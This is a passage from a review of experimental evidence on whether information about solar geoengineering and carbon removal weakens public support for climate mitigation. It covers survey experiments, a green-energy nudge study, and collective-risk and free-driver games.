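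Compared with the text about racism, the solar text had no significant effect on any of the five outcomes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo then ran equivalence tests. In such a test, researchers choose one bound below zero and one above, then test separately whether the data rule out an effect at or beyond each bound. If the data rule out both, the true effect very probably lies between the bounds.

All five outcomes passed the equivalence test with bounds of plus and minus 0.075, even at the 1 percent significance level. The bound is a standardised regression coefficient, which also depends on how many participants read the solar text, and in this experiment it corresponds to about 0.15 SD. On the five-point scales, the result rules out a change of more than about 0.2 points. For donations, the bound is about five percentage points, which is fairly loose because only about 15 percent of people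 gave to the climate charity, and a five-point fall would mean losing a third of them.

With tighter bounds of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD, the carbon tax result no longer passed the equivalence test. The best estimate was a fall of 0.08 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.083), so a fall of around 0.1 SD remains possible. In an evenly divided referendum, a shift of that size would change the vote by four or five percentage points. An effect that psychologists call negligible could therefore decide a close vote, although the data don't show that such a fall occurred.

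The sample matched the American population well in age, sex and ethnicity, but 57 percent of participants were liberal and only 24 percent conservative. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also concede that by hiding the study's purpose, they may have made the text on solar geoengineering too easy to overlook among the other topics. But few participants failed the questions about what they had read, so most had at least taken it in.

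### Solar geoengineering compared with a message about mitigation

The main analysis compares each climate text with the text about racism, but the regression results also allow a comparison between the two climate texts. After adjustment for background characteristics, people who read about solar geoengineering scored 0.03 points lower than the racism group on intention to cut their own emissions, while people who read about mitigation scored 0.155 points higher. The mitigation group therefore scored about 0.19 points, or 0.13 SD, higher than the solar geoengineering group.

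This gap is calculated from the published table, which does not give the covariance between the two estimates needed for an exact test. However, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo test the gap directly in their appendix and find it significant at the 1 percent level. They do not regard it as moral hazard, because the solar text left people's intentions roughly where they would otherwise have been. The gap appeared because the mitigation text raised those intentions.

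That seems right if the question is whether hearing about solar geoengineering weakens people's resolve to cut emissions. But public attention is limited, and coverage of solar geoengineering may displace other climate news. If a newspaper has room for one article and runs one on aerosol injection instead of home heating, its readers may miss a prompt to cut their emissions. The evidence for this effect is weak. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had not planned this comparison in advance, and the mitigation text did little to increase donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. People who have just read about cutting emissions may also find it easier to say they intend to.

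### More alarm, but no clear rise in support

In April 2024, Antoan and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans, all of whom first read how carbon emissions warm the planet. One group read nothing more. A second read that cutting emissions is essential, with a list of steps to take. A third read about aerosol injection and its risks and benefits, and a fourth read both messages. Participants then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards, subsidies for renewable energy and more nuclear power. The researchers averaged the ratings into one index.

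None of the messages significantly changed support for the policies, though the estimates were all slightly positive. People who read both messages scored 0.053 SD higher than those who read neither (p = 0.099), which implies a plausible range from about −0.01 to 0.12 SD. Most people who read the aerosol text took in its main point, as about 70 percent of them recognised releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere as an idea some experts consider promising, compared with about 20 percent of everyone else.

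People who had read about aerosol injection also agreed less, by 0.144 SD, that there was a good chance technology would completely solve global warming within 50 years without significant emissions cuts. They agreed more, by 0.195 SD, that without emissions cuts now, the world would probably have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences. Reading this balanced text therefore moved people away from the conclusion critics expect them to draw, that engineers will take care of the problem.

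Antoan and colleagues interpret these changes as a "clarion call" that affects attitudes, even though average support for the policies hardly moved. The rise of 0.195 SD may partly reflect learning. Participants had just read about a risky technology that scientists are studying, which gave them a new reason to agree that the future might require one. Worry about the effects of warming rose by only 0.036 SD, which could be chance (p = 0.066).

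Learning about solar geoengineering could prompt people to do more about climate change by making it seem worse, or by making them want to prevent anyone from ever using the technology. Merk tried to distinguish the two effects. Of the Germans who read about aerosol injection, 42 percent said it made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3 percent said it made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed bought about as many extra offsets as those who were more alarmed, so alarm does not seem to explain the extra purchases.

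Merk therefore favours the explanation that people bought offsets because they wanted to prevent deployment. People who opposed even laboratory research on aerosol injection, or were unsure about it, bought more offsets than people who had not read about it. Those with no objection to the research also bought more, and Merk attributes this to people accepting research without accepting deployment. This makes the explanation hard to refute, since it fits both supporters and opponents of the research. Also, only people who had read the aerosol text answered the question about research, so Merk was comparing subsets of these readers, grouped by their answers, with the whole of the other groups. Random assignment does not guarantee that such groups are alike.

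The experiments also disagree about whose support for mitigation rises. In Antoan and colleagues' sample, support rose by about 0.12 SD among people who had little prior concern about climate change, while the estimate for liberals was slightly negative. Cherry and colleagues instead found the increase among egalitarians and communitarians, who are more likely to be liberal. The differences between subgroups in Antoan and colleagues' study narrowly missed statistical significance, and at least one of these opposing patterns may be due to chance.

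### Optimistic, disastrous and balanced descriptions

The main evidence that reading about solar geoengineering can lower support for mitigation comes from an American experiment by Raimi, Maki, Dana and Vandenbergh (2019), which compared different descriptions of geoengineering. Later papers disagree about what it found. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo write that support fell under every framing of the problem, though the size and significance of the fall varied with the description. Antoan and colleagues attribute the fall to a highly optimistic text, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", and report no such effect from a moderate one.

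According to the experiment's abstract, people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported mitigation less, as critics predict. People who read that it would be disastrous considered the technology riskier and also supported mitigation less. A text that called geoengineering a partial solution was less likely to reduce support. Support fell among both conservatives and other participants.

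Moral hazard doesn't explain why support fell after people read the disastrous description, since nobody relaxes because of a fix they expect to end in disaster. The idea that people mitigate to avoid a frightening technology doesn't explain it either, since support should then have risen. Bleak descriptions may discourage people about climate policy in general, but that is a guess.

The optimistic description matters more for policy. Most other researchers used neutral or balanced texts to imitate responsible journalism or scientists' descriptions of the technology. A company that sells cooling services or a politician who opposes a carbon tax has less reason to mention the drawbacks. The experiments with balanced texts therefore show how people respond to careful information and may underestimate the effect of a sales campaign. Merk and Wagner ran a much larger trial on Facebook and also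 found effects only with extreme messengers and wording.

An appealing description of solar geoengineering does not always lower support for a carbon tax. In *The Role of Responsibility and Behavior Change on Support for Climate Policies*, Yagnaraman and Loewenstein (2024) told some Americans that the government would carry out solar geoengineering and that citizens would not need to change their habits or purchases. They expected this text to reduce support for the tax. According to their conference poster, it did not in a study of 999 people, and varying the description of geoengineering made no difference in a second study of 1,004.

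Who delivers a message about solar geoengineering may matter more than its wording. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American voters saw messages from sources linked to different parties. The messages presented solar geoengineering as an addition to mitigation, a replacement for it, or a moral hazard. Voters' trust in the messenger and support for the technology depended strongly on whether the source shared their party, and this effect outweighed any effect of the message. The experiment measured support for solar geoengineering, so it does not show whether a trusted politician could use the technology to talk people out of mitigation.

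### What one short text can show

The table compares the main experiments. The SD figures for Merk and for Cherry and colleagues are approximate and were calculated from their unadjusted results, while those for Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo were calculated from their regressions.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure of mitigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk | 658 in Germany | Carbon offsets bought | +0.15 SD, not significant before adjustment |
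| Fairbrother | Representative sample in Britain | Willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy | No effect on most people |
| Raimi and colleagues | United States | Support for mitigation | Fell after an optimistic or a disastrous text |
| Cherry and colleagues | 1,571 in the United States | Vote on a carbon tax | +0.07 SD, not significant before adjustment |
| Austin and Converse | 2,514 in eight experiments | Commitment to mitigation | No strong or reliable effect |
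| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | 2,284 in the United States | Carbon tax support; share giving to a climate charity | −0.06 SD; +0.02 SD; neither significant |
| Antoan and colleagues | 2,509 in the United States | Support for eight policies | +0.05 SD after both messages, not significant |

Some estimates are positive and others negative, and none reaches 0.2 SD in either direction. A short, balanced introduction to solar geoengineering is therefore unlikely to cause a large fall in support for mitigation, at least in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from. A fall or rise of 0.05 or 0.1 SD is much harder to exclude.

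An experiment could also find no effect because a few paragraphs rarely change anyone's views on climate policy. There is some sign of this in Antoan and colleagues' mitigation message, which stressed that cutting emissions is essential but did not significantly raise support for cutting them. This makes it less reassuring when a text about solar geoengineering does not reduce that support.

By contrast, Yagnaraman and Loewenstein's third study found that telling people about a "nudge" towards green energy, meaning a small change in how a choice is presented, reduced their support for a carbon tax. An earlier experiment had found the same. This kind of survey can therefore detect crowding out when the alternative seems quick and easy. A balanced account of aerosol injection, which mentions possible harm to rainfall or the ozone layer, may not make it sound like an easy solution.

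Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only a first reaction. Most participants had known little or nothing about the technology, and they answered within minutes of reading about it. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public response to solar geoengineering*, did find lasting effects when they tested positive and negative arguments from American news coverage in a two-wave survey. The arguments had strong and durable effects on people's beliefs about aerosol injection and their support for it. But this doesn't show that support for mitigation changed, and a single reading can't show how people would respond to a programme that had visibly cooled the planet.

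Opinions may also change once politicians take sides, which could make earlier experiments a poor guide. Policy & Politics' *Not Yet Partisan* (2026) describes research in which Americans' broad cultural outlook helps to explain their attitudes to solar geoengineering, before such issues divide people along party lines. Public opinion may in any case have little influence on the outcome, as the researcher Olaf Corry objected in reply to Antoan and colleagues.

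### Worry about moral hazard and support for the technology

In other studies, researchers have asked people what they think of the moral hazard argument itself. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, tested how convincing 610 people in Britain found it, distinguishing between a person's own behaviour, other people's behaviour and the response of politicians. According to Merk, who cites this and several other studies, members of the public find the argument convincing and fear that solar geoengineering would become an excuse to continue carbon-intensive lifestyles.

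Such a fear is weak evidence that the effect exists, because people can be wrong about how others would respond, and someone who foresees the danger may be less likely than most to give in to it. But the fear shows that the concern isn't confined to academic critics.

A much larger survey asked more than 30,000 people in 30 countries about solar geoengineering and carbon removal. Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering* (2025) reports the findings from an interview with Chad Baum of Aarhus University, who conducted the survey. Only about a fifth of participants knew of any of the technologies, so everyone read short descriptions first. They then rated several possible risks, including that geoengineering would reduce the motivation to cut emissions.

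People in the global South worried more about that risk and the others than people in the global North did, but they also supported the technologies more. Baum's explanation is that they have lived through more natural disasters, regard climate change as the greater threat, and have more hope that technology can help.

However, the comparison is between regions, so it does not establish that the individuals who worried most were also the strongest supporters. A region could score high on both if some of its people were worried and others were enthusiastic. The survey also gave everyone the descriptions, so there was no control group to show whether reading them changed support for mitigation.

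## Survey experiments on carbon removal

In most experiments, reading about carbon removal, like reading about solar geoengineering, has changed support for mitigation very little. An experiment published in 2017 suggested that reading about removal makes climate change seem less threatening and so weakens support for cutting emissions. The same researchers looked for this effect again five years later and mostly failed to find it. Support for a carbon tax fell much more clearly in experiments where the alternative was a "nudge" that promised greener electricity at almost no cost.

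### Why removal might affect opinion differently

Carbon removal sounds less drastic than dimming the sun, especially when it is done with trees. In *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies*, Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026) linked public support to how natural a technology seems, using two American studies of six removal methods and four low-carbon energy technologies. According to *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*, direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air, tends to get less support than planting forests, and people often see it as artificial and risky. Participants in a Swiss survey cited there thought it had the greatest risks and the smallest benefits of five removal methods.

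Removal also acts on the cause of warming, although many people disagree. *Public perceptions of carbon dioxide removal*, which covers the United States and Britain, reports that people thought removal was too slow a response to the climate crisis and did not think it addressed the root causes. They may have been thinking of how societies produce and use energy, which removal does not change.

People can also easily mistake removal for a complete substitute for mitigation, and conclude that enough trees or machines would make emissions cuts unnecessary. Few people know enough about removal to see how far it is from the scale this would require. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, find that surveys often report low familiarity with removal methods, and warn that the opinions people express may change easily.

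### A weaker sense of threat

Campbell-Arvai, Hart, Raimi and Wolske (2017) surveyed 984 American adults online. Some read about carbon removal in general, while others read about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, direct air capture or reforestation. The researchers compared each group with a control group on how threatening participants found climate change and how strongly they supported mitigation policies.

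People who read about either carbon removal in general or a specific method (bioenergy with carbon capture or direct air capture) found climate change less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported mitigation less. This pattern was stronger among conservatives, but according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, it also appeared among moderates and liberals.

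Reforestation had no such indirect effect, and it directly increased support for mitigation among conservatives. EPIC suggests that people may have thought forests would remove too little carbon to reduce the threat, or may have seen reforestation as more natural. Reforestation was the most benign-sounding method, so the lack of measurable harm to support counts against the idea that removal is dangerous to mitigation because it sounds harmless.

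The effect of the other texts was indirect, which is weaker evidence than it may seem. A text may also affect support directly, for example by making the climate problem seem solvable and therefore worth the effort. Suppose that a text lowers the perceived threat by 0.2 points, and that people who perceive one point less threat support mitigation by half a point less. The indirect effect is then a fall of 0.1 points. If the direct effects add 0.1 points, overall support does not change. The 2017 experiment found positive direct effects that partly offset the indirect ones in some cases.

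The link between perceived threat and policy support is also only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the texts but could not assign how threatened people felt. Liberals, for instance, may both worry more about the climate and prefer more regulation for other reasons. If so, changing someone's sense of threat might change their support by less than the correlation implies. Wolske nevertheless told EPIC that discussing removal with moderates or liberals "undermines their support" for climate policies. The evidence for an effect through perceived threat is not enough to show that their overall support fell.

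### The attempt to find the effect again

In 2022 the same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, published two new experiments. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed because only some had reminded participants what climate change does. *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes the design. The first experiment, part of a national survey, tested a message about removal alone. The second used four groups to measure the effects of information about removal and about climate impacts, such as heat waves and floods, separately and together.

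A four-group design avoids a common confusion by letting researchers compare people who had the same information about climate impacts but did or did not read about carbon removal. If a text describes floods before it introduces removal, the floods may make readers more worried while removal makes them less worried. A comparison with people who read nothing could then show no change, even though both parts of the text had an effect.

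Information about carbon removal mostly had no effect on perceived threat or support for mitigation, and it never made people more concerned. Information about climate impacts made climate change seem more threatening and indirectly raised support for policy. In the first experiment, support may have fallen very slightly after the removal message, but this result depended on whether the researchers adjusted for political ideology, so any effect was probably close to the smallest the experiment could detect.

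These results cast doubt on the 2017 finding but don't explain it. The removal text made little difference, whether or not participants also read about climate impacts. If the 2017 effect had appeared because participants had no reminder of those impacts, it should have returned among people who read only about removal and shrunk among those who read about both. The 2017 effect may have depended on the particular texts used, or it may have been small and partly due to chance. Austin and Converse's eight experiments, some of them on removal, also found no strong or reliable effect. As with solar geoengineering, though, a small fall in support remains possible.

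In the 2022 experiments, information about climate impacts, not about carbon removal, increased concern about climate change. *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods* (Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly cites these experiments as evidence that learning about removal may increase concern.

Hart concluded that people who communicate with the public need not worry much that discussing carbon removal will weaken support for climate policy. That seems reasonable for ordinary journalism, since Bellamy and colleagues find that most newspaper articles on removal follow the recommended practice, such as stressing the need to cut emissions and not presenting removal as an alternative.

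### Why supporters of direct air capture also expect moral hazard

Fear of moral hazard could itself do harm if it led people to reject a technology they need. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, therefore tested whether different descriptions of direct air capture changed support for the technology itself. Their 2,891 American participants answered at most ten questions in exchange for access to paywalled websites.

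Everyone first read a short introduction to direct air capture. Some then read that it was essential for halting global warming in time, and others read that the need for it depended on how fast the world cut emissions in the next ten years. A third of the sample read neither statement. Participants also read either that direct air capture could remove past emissions or that it could stop future emissions from adding to the carbon dioxide in the air, or they read nothing about timing. These combinations made nine groups of roughly 300 to 330 people. Their average support on a seven-point scale was as follows.

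| Text about the need for direct air capture | No text about timing | Removes past emissions | Removes future emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| It is essential | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| It depends on emissions cuts | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.15 |

Sloot and Bostrom expected texts that pointed to a conflict with mitigation to lower support, and the text about future emissions did, by 0.35 points. They expected the statement that direct air capture was essential to raise support, but it lowered support by 0.33 points. Both effects are a little under 0.2 SD. No text significantly changed how much people expected direct air capture to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

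Even these small effects may have little to do with the content of the texts. Both figures are comparisons with the group that read neither kind of text, and support in each of the other eight groups was between 0.24 and 0.52 points lower than in that group. Reading any extra text may have made people slightly less enthusiastic, or the comparison group may have scored unusually high by chance. Averaged over all three versions of the timing text, support was 4.18 among people who read that direct air capture was essential and 4.27 among those who read nothing about the need for it.

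Both texts about the need for direct air capture lowered support among people who worried little about climate change, but not among those who worried a lot. The "essential" text warned of worse climate catastrophes and cited agreement among the world's scientists, which may have put off people who already doubted such warnings. This would not explain why the other text had a similar effect.

Participants also divided a budget between direct air capture on one side and renewable energy and efficiency on the other. On average they gave slightly more to renewables and efficiency, and none of the texts significantly changed the split. The split is the survey's closest measure of support for mitigation. But everyone had already read about direct air capture, so the result cannot show whether learning about it had reduced their preference for renewables.

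Responses differed most clearly by whether people had heard of carbon removal and how much they worried about climate change. The 43 percent who had already heard that machines or other means could remove carbon dioxide from the air supported direct air capture more than the rest (an average of 4.59 against 3.89). They also agreed more that it would prolong the use of fossil fuels (4.01 against 3.71), and they gave it a slightly smaller share of the budget. People who worried more about climate change showed the same pattern, with worry correlated at 0.44 with support for direct air capture and 0.30 with expecting moral hazard, but −0.06 with the technology's share of the budget.

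These attitudes are compatible. Someone who is frightened by climate change may want every available tool, but doubt that governments and companies will use carbon removal to supplement emissions cuts. When removal and renewables compete for a single budget, that person puts renewables first. *Public attitudes and emotions toward novel carbon removal methods* similarly finds that people who worry more about the climate have stronger emotions about removal, both positive and negative. The paper suggests this is probably because the urgency of the problem conflicts with concern about deterring emissions cuts.

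Dörpmund and colleagues found something similar in people taking a six-week online course on carbon removal, who became both more accepting and more critical of the methods. The evidence is thin, however. Only 83 of the 366 people who answered the first survey answered the second, and the researchers could match the answers of just 29. The participants were also already unusually interested in climate solutions.

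Part of the pattern in Sloot and Bostrom's data may come from how people fill in surveys. Participants rated both support and moral hazard on a seven-star scale, and some people give high ratings to almost any statement, particularly on a subject they know little about. This habit would make supporters seem to expect more moral hazard. Consistent with this, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.50 among people who had never heard of removing carbon dioxide from the air, but only 0.23 among those who had. The budget answers are harder to explain this way because they did not use stars.

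People can also expect moral hazard that does not occur. In the game described in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022), players acting as policymakers expected citizens to stop contributing to mitigation, but the citizens kept contributing.

### Who endorses removal, and what people expect it to do

*Removing carbon, governing deployment* (Scott-Buechler, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,488 American adults about carbon removal policy. Respondents generally expected such policy to reduce the country's fossil fuel use and increase its renewable energy use. They saw removal as an addition to mitigation, and few seemed to see it as an excuse for delay.

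The published estimates imply that the statistical model's reference person, a white woman who votes Democrat and did not go to college, has about a 62 percent chance of expecting more renewable energy but only about a 20 percent chance of expecting a great increase. These estimates support a milder reading than that of an earlier version of the study, *Removing carbon, restoring trust*, which describes the result as strong public optimism.

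This optimism does not rule out moral hazard, because someone who believes a removal law will cut fossil fuel use may see less need for a separate law to do so. Some of the optimism may rest on a misunderstanding, since the benefit people mentioned most often after jobs was cleaner air, which most removal methods cannot provide.

Scott-Buechler remarks that if a moral hazard exists among political elites, the public shows little awareness of it. This may be because politicians are not using carbon removal to postpone emissions cuts, or because they are doing so unnoticed, in which case voters are unlikely to punish them for it. A survey of voters cannot show which explanation is correct.

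Measured public awareness of moral hazard also depends on how researchers ask about it. Scott-Buechler let people say whether removal policy would raise or lower fossil fuel use, and most said it would lower it. Sloot and Bostrom instead asked people whether they agreed that direct air capture would prolong the use of fossil fuels, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Many people may not think of the moral hazard argument themselves but accept it when they hear it.

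People were more suspicious of the companies involved. Scott-Buechler asked participants whether an endorsement would increase or decrease their support for a law to invest in carbon removal. Compared with an endorsement from a community leader, one from an environmental group raised the odds of a more favourable answer by 52 percent, and one from a fossil fuel company lowered them by 34 percent. In the earlier version's regression, these figures apply to Democrats, and the estimates for Republicans imply that neither endorsement made much difference.

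Support also depended on which party's lawmakers proposed the law. Among Democrats, the odds of supporting it were 58 percent lower if only Republicans had proposed it than if both parties had. Among Republicans, the odds were about 1.96 times as high. The earlier version gives this figure as 4.66, but that is the ratio of the Republican effect to the Democratic effect. Multiplying it by the Democratic effect of 0.42 gives 1.96.

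Distrust of fossil fuel companies might make it harder for them to persuade voters that carbon removal justifies delaying emissions cuts. People who saw the fossil fuel endorsement were also somewhat less likely to expect more renewable energy, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). But participants were judging a removal law, and nobody measured whether the endorsement changed their support for a carbon tax.

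### A painless alternative to a carbon tax

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested whether a cheap and easy climate policy reduces support for a harder, more effective one. The easy policy was a green energy nudge, in which electricity companies would automatically enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The harder policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

In some experiments, participants imagined that they were policymakers. Some could introduce only the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In other experiments, all participants decided on both policies, but some considered the nudge first and others the tax. In every comparison, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available or came first.

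| Participants compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online participants | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 who read that the tax would be costly | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 who read that the tax would be costly | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 409 online participants | 61% | 43% | Yes |
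| 321 alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 379 online participants | 70% | 60% | No |

Participants could choose both policies, so they did not have to give up the tax to get the nudge. They were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once, since a nudge towards saving for retirement left support for the carbon tax at 44 percent. Support for the green energy nudge also did not fall when people decided on the tax first.

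Many people seem to have overestimated how much the nudge would reduce emissions. In the first experiment, they rated it about as effective as the tax, although the tax would do far more. The policy school alumni even thought the nudge slightly more effective. Support for the tax also fell among the alumni surveyed, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. However, some people who knew the tax was more effective also stopped supporting it, perhaps because the nudge gave them a reason to avoid the cost.

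In the last experiment, some participants read that the nudge would have only a small total effect and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. Of these participants, 72 percent supported the carbon tax, compared with 60 percent of those who saw the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Explaining that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the carbon tax to 73 percent.

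Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein conclude that honest information about the nudge can prevent it from crowding out the tax. The experiment does not quite establish this, because no group read the same information without seeing the nudge first. Learning that most emissions come from other sources might raise support for a carbon tax even among people who had never seen the nudge. Still, the result is encouraging for policymakers who want both, since they could be frank about the nudge's limits without losing support for it.

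In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues later proposed a related explanation, that measures aimed at individual behaviour compete with systemic reforms for people's limited attention. Carbon removal could compete for attention in the same way. But the average effect of the green energy nudge was about 0.3 SD, larger than in most experiments on removal or solar geoengineering.

The difference may arise partly because participants in the nudge experiments could adopt the easy policy and feel that they had dealt with the problem, whereas most people in the removal experiments only read about a technology. A closer test would let people vote on a removal subsidy before they voted on a carbon tax. Some could first read how small a share of emissions removal offsets today.

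## Games and a field trial with real stakes

Survey respondents can support a carbon tax without spending any money or considering what anyone else will do. Governments that cut emissions bear a cost, and each has to guess how the others will act. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo went beyond opinions by recording donations and petition clicks, but their participants still acted alone. Other researchers have therefore paid people to play games in which mitigation costs money and the group has a cheap technical fix available. Players have mostly contributed as much to mitigation with the fix as without it, and sometimes more. A trial on Facebook reached far more people, but its results are harder to interpret.

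### How a collective-risk game works

Each player receives tokens, and the researchers exchange any the player still has at the end for money. A simulated disaster will destroy some or all of the tokens unless the group pays enough into a shared account. These payments represent mitigation.

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) used a version of this game in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*. In some rounds, four players start with 50 tokens each, and every token put into a shared account saves 1 percent of what each player has left, so 100 tokens save everything. If each player contributes 20, the account holds 80, and everyone keeps 80 percent of their remaining 30 tokens, which is 24. If one player then contributes one more token, the group's total rises because the other three gain 0.3 each, but that player drops to about 23.5.

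If all four players think only of their own earnings, they contribute only 10 tokens each and finish with 16. If each contributed 25, they would all finish with 25. Real players usually end up between these outcomes, and their contributions tend to fall over the rounds. Without a fix, groups in this experiment contributed 78 tokens on average.

### Cooling as a free second chance

In their 2022 experiment, Cherry and colleagues added solar geoengineering to a game of this kind. The players, 120 students at Appalachian State University in North Carolina, took part online in groups of three. In each round they had 100 tokens, and the more the group paid in, the less each member lost.

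Of these students, 63 played this game for 15 rounds. The other 57 played it for five rounds and then had an extra stage in the last ten rounds. After seeing how much the group had mitigated, each player could choose a level of cooling at no cost, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Cooling reduced the remaining loss but could not eliminate it, and a group that had mitigated more needed less cooling. The three players had different ideal levels, and each lost money if the actual level was above or below their own.

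Players could not communicate, and the computer reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Pay depended on two randomly drawn rounds and averaged about $21 for a little over an hour.

Both sets of players contributed about 48 tokens each to mitigation in the first five rounds. In the last ten, average contributions fell to 32.6 tokens among players without the cooling option and to 41.0, about a quarter more, among those with it (p = 0.029 after adjustment).

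Part of the gap may have come from the break in play when the rules changed, which only the players with the cooling option had. In similar games, contributions often recover for a while after researchers stop and restart play. Reshuffling also meant that players in the same session influenced one another. The experiment therefore compares four sessions with four others, so its result is less certain than it would be with 600 independent groups.

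### Fear of cooling by someone else

Cherry and colleagues suggest that players mitigated more to limit how much someone else would cool, as in Millard-Ball's model of the threatened island. Players had some reason to worry, since the chosen level of cooling averaged 78, about 25 percent above the best level for the group. The player who wanted the most cooling was usually responsible.

Fear of over-deployment is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Mitigation increased among players with different ideal levels of cooling, including the player who wanted the most. That player had little reason to fear that others would choose too much.

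The 2023 game offers a better test because the danger varied. If a group contributed fewer than 100 tokens, any one member could deploy a fix for everybody. The fix either saved all the remaining tokens or destroyed them, and players knew the odds before they decided how much to contribute. Of the 104 participants, 48 had this option from the first round, so a change of rules halfway through cannot explain the results.

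| Chance that the fix works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who chose to deploy, if their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix available | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

Groups contributed significantly more when the fix was dangerous, as they would if players feared that someone else would deploy it. That fear was reasonable, since 15 percent of players chose to deploy the fix when it had an even chance of working. If players decide independently at that rate, about half of all four-player groups will include at least one who deploys it. With a 10 percent chance of success, the share falls to about a quarter, even though deploying the fix was then nearly always a bad bet.

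But contributions were almost the same whether the chance of success was 10, 30 or 50 percent. Players seem to have reacted more to the existence of a dangerous option than to its odds of success.

When the fix was nearly safe, contributions fell by 16 percent. The fall was not statistically significant, but with only three sessions in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real fall of that size. Contributing less would also have been sensible, because with equal endowments, members of a group that contributed nothing and relied on the 90 percent fix could expect 45 tokens each, compared with 25 from full mitigation. Cherry and colleagues' theoretical model predicted no contributions at all in this case. Players therefore relied on the fix much less than their own earnings would have justified, whereas critics of geoengineering fear that people will rely on it too much.

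### Over-deployment when cooling is the only choice

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports a game in which players could deploy solar geoengineering but not mitigate. Students in Bologna played in teams of two, because teams usually reason more carefully than individuals. The instructions called cooling "production" and never mentioned the climate.

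In the larger version, six teams shared one climate. Two teams wanted a total of 2 units of cooling, two wanted 6, and two wanted 10. A team paid 4 tokens for each unit it produced and lost 10 tokens for each unit the total was above or below its ideal. The best total for the group was 6, but at that point a team that wanted 10 units could still gain by spending 4 tokens on another unit to avoid losing 10 tokens.

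Total cooling averaged 9.8, close to the 10 that Weitzman's "free driver" theory predicts. Groups earned 82 percent of the most they could have earned together. Teams that wanted the most cooling produced 86 percent of it and earned 65 percent more than teams that wanted the least.

In other sessions, teams could also undo one another's cooling. Total net cooling then averaged almost exactly 6 units, but joint earnings fell to 34 percent of the best possible, half of what theory predicted. Groups hit 6 in only 4.4 percent of rounds. They produced no net cooling or even warmed the climate in about 23 percent of rounds, and produced 15 units or more in about 16 percent. These swings reduced earnings about twice as much as the effort teams wasted working against each other.

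Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) replicated the main result in a second laboratory. In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, they ran a similar game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming and found too much cooling in every version. On average, though, the player who wanted the most cooling chose less than theory predicts, and the others added small amounts. Paying countries to limit their cooling may not solve the problem either. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let players pay one another. In theory the payments should have worked, but they had only a modest effect.

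Players in these games could not mitigate, so the results are not evidence for or against moral hazard. They do support one premise of the argument that geoengineering could increase mitigation, namely that other countries have reason to fear a free driver.

### Policymakers who expect citizens to slacken

In another game, one player decided for the others whether to use the fix. Andrews, Delton and Kline describe this experiment in *Climate Games* (2024) and first published it in 2022 as *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*.

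Four online participants played citizens and a fifth played a policymaker. Each citizen had 100 tokens, worth one cent each, and the group would lose everything unless the citizens contributed a total of 160 tokens, an average of 40 each. The policymaker had 60 tokens at risk and could not contribute, but learned whether geoengineering had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of working and then decided whether to use it. Geoengineering cost nothing to use, prevented the loss completely if it worked, and did no harm if it failed.

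The citizens knew the five possible odds of the fix working and whether the policymaker had used it, but not which odds applied or whether it had worked. They contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker had used it. This is fairly strong evidence against overconfidence, because relying on the fix was not a foolish gamble. Citizens who contributed 40 tokens each were sure to keep 60, while a citizen who contributed nothing and relied on the fix, which had an average 50 percent chance of working, could expect to keep 50.

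Policymakers behaved as if they expected citizens to reduce their own efforts. When the fix had a 90 percent chance of working, 99 percent of policymakers used it, but only 39 percent did when the chance was 10 percent. A policymaker who trusted citizens to keep up their efforts would have used it every time.

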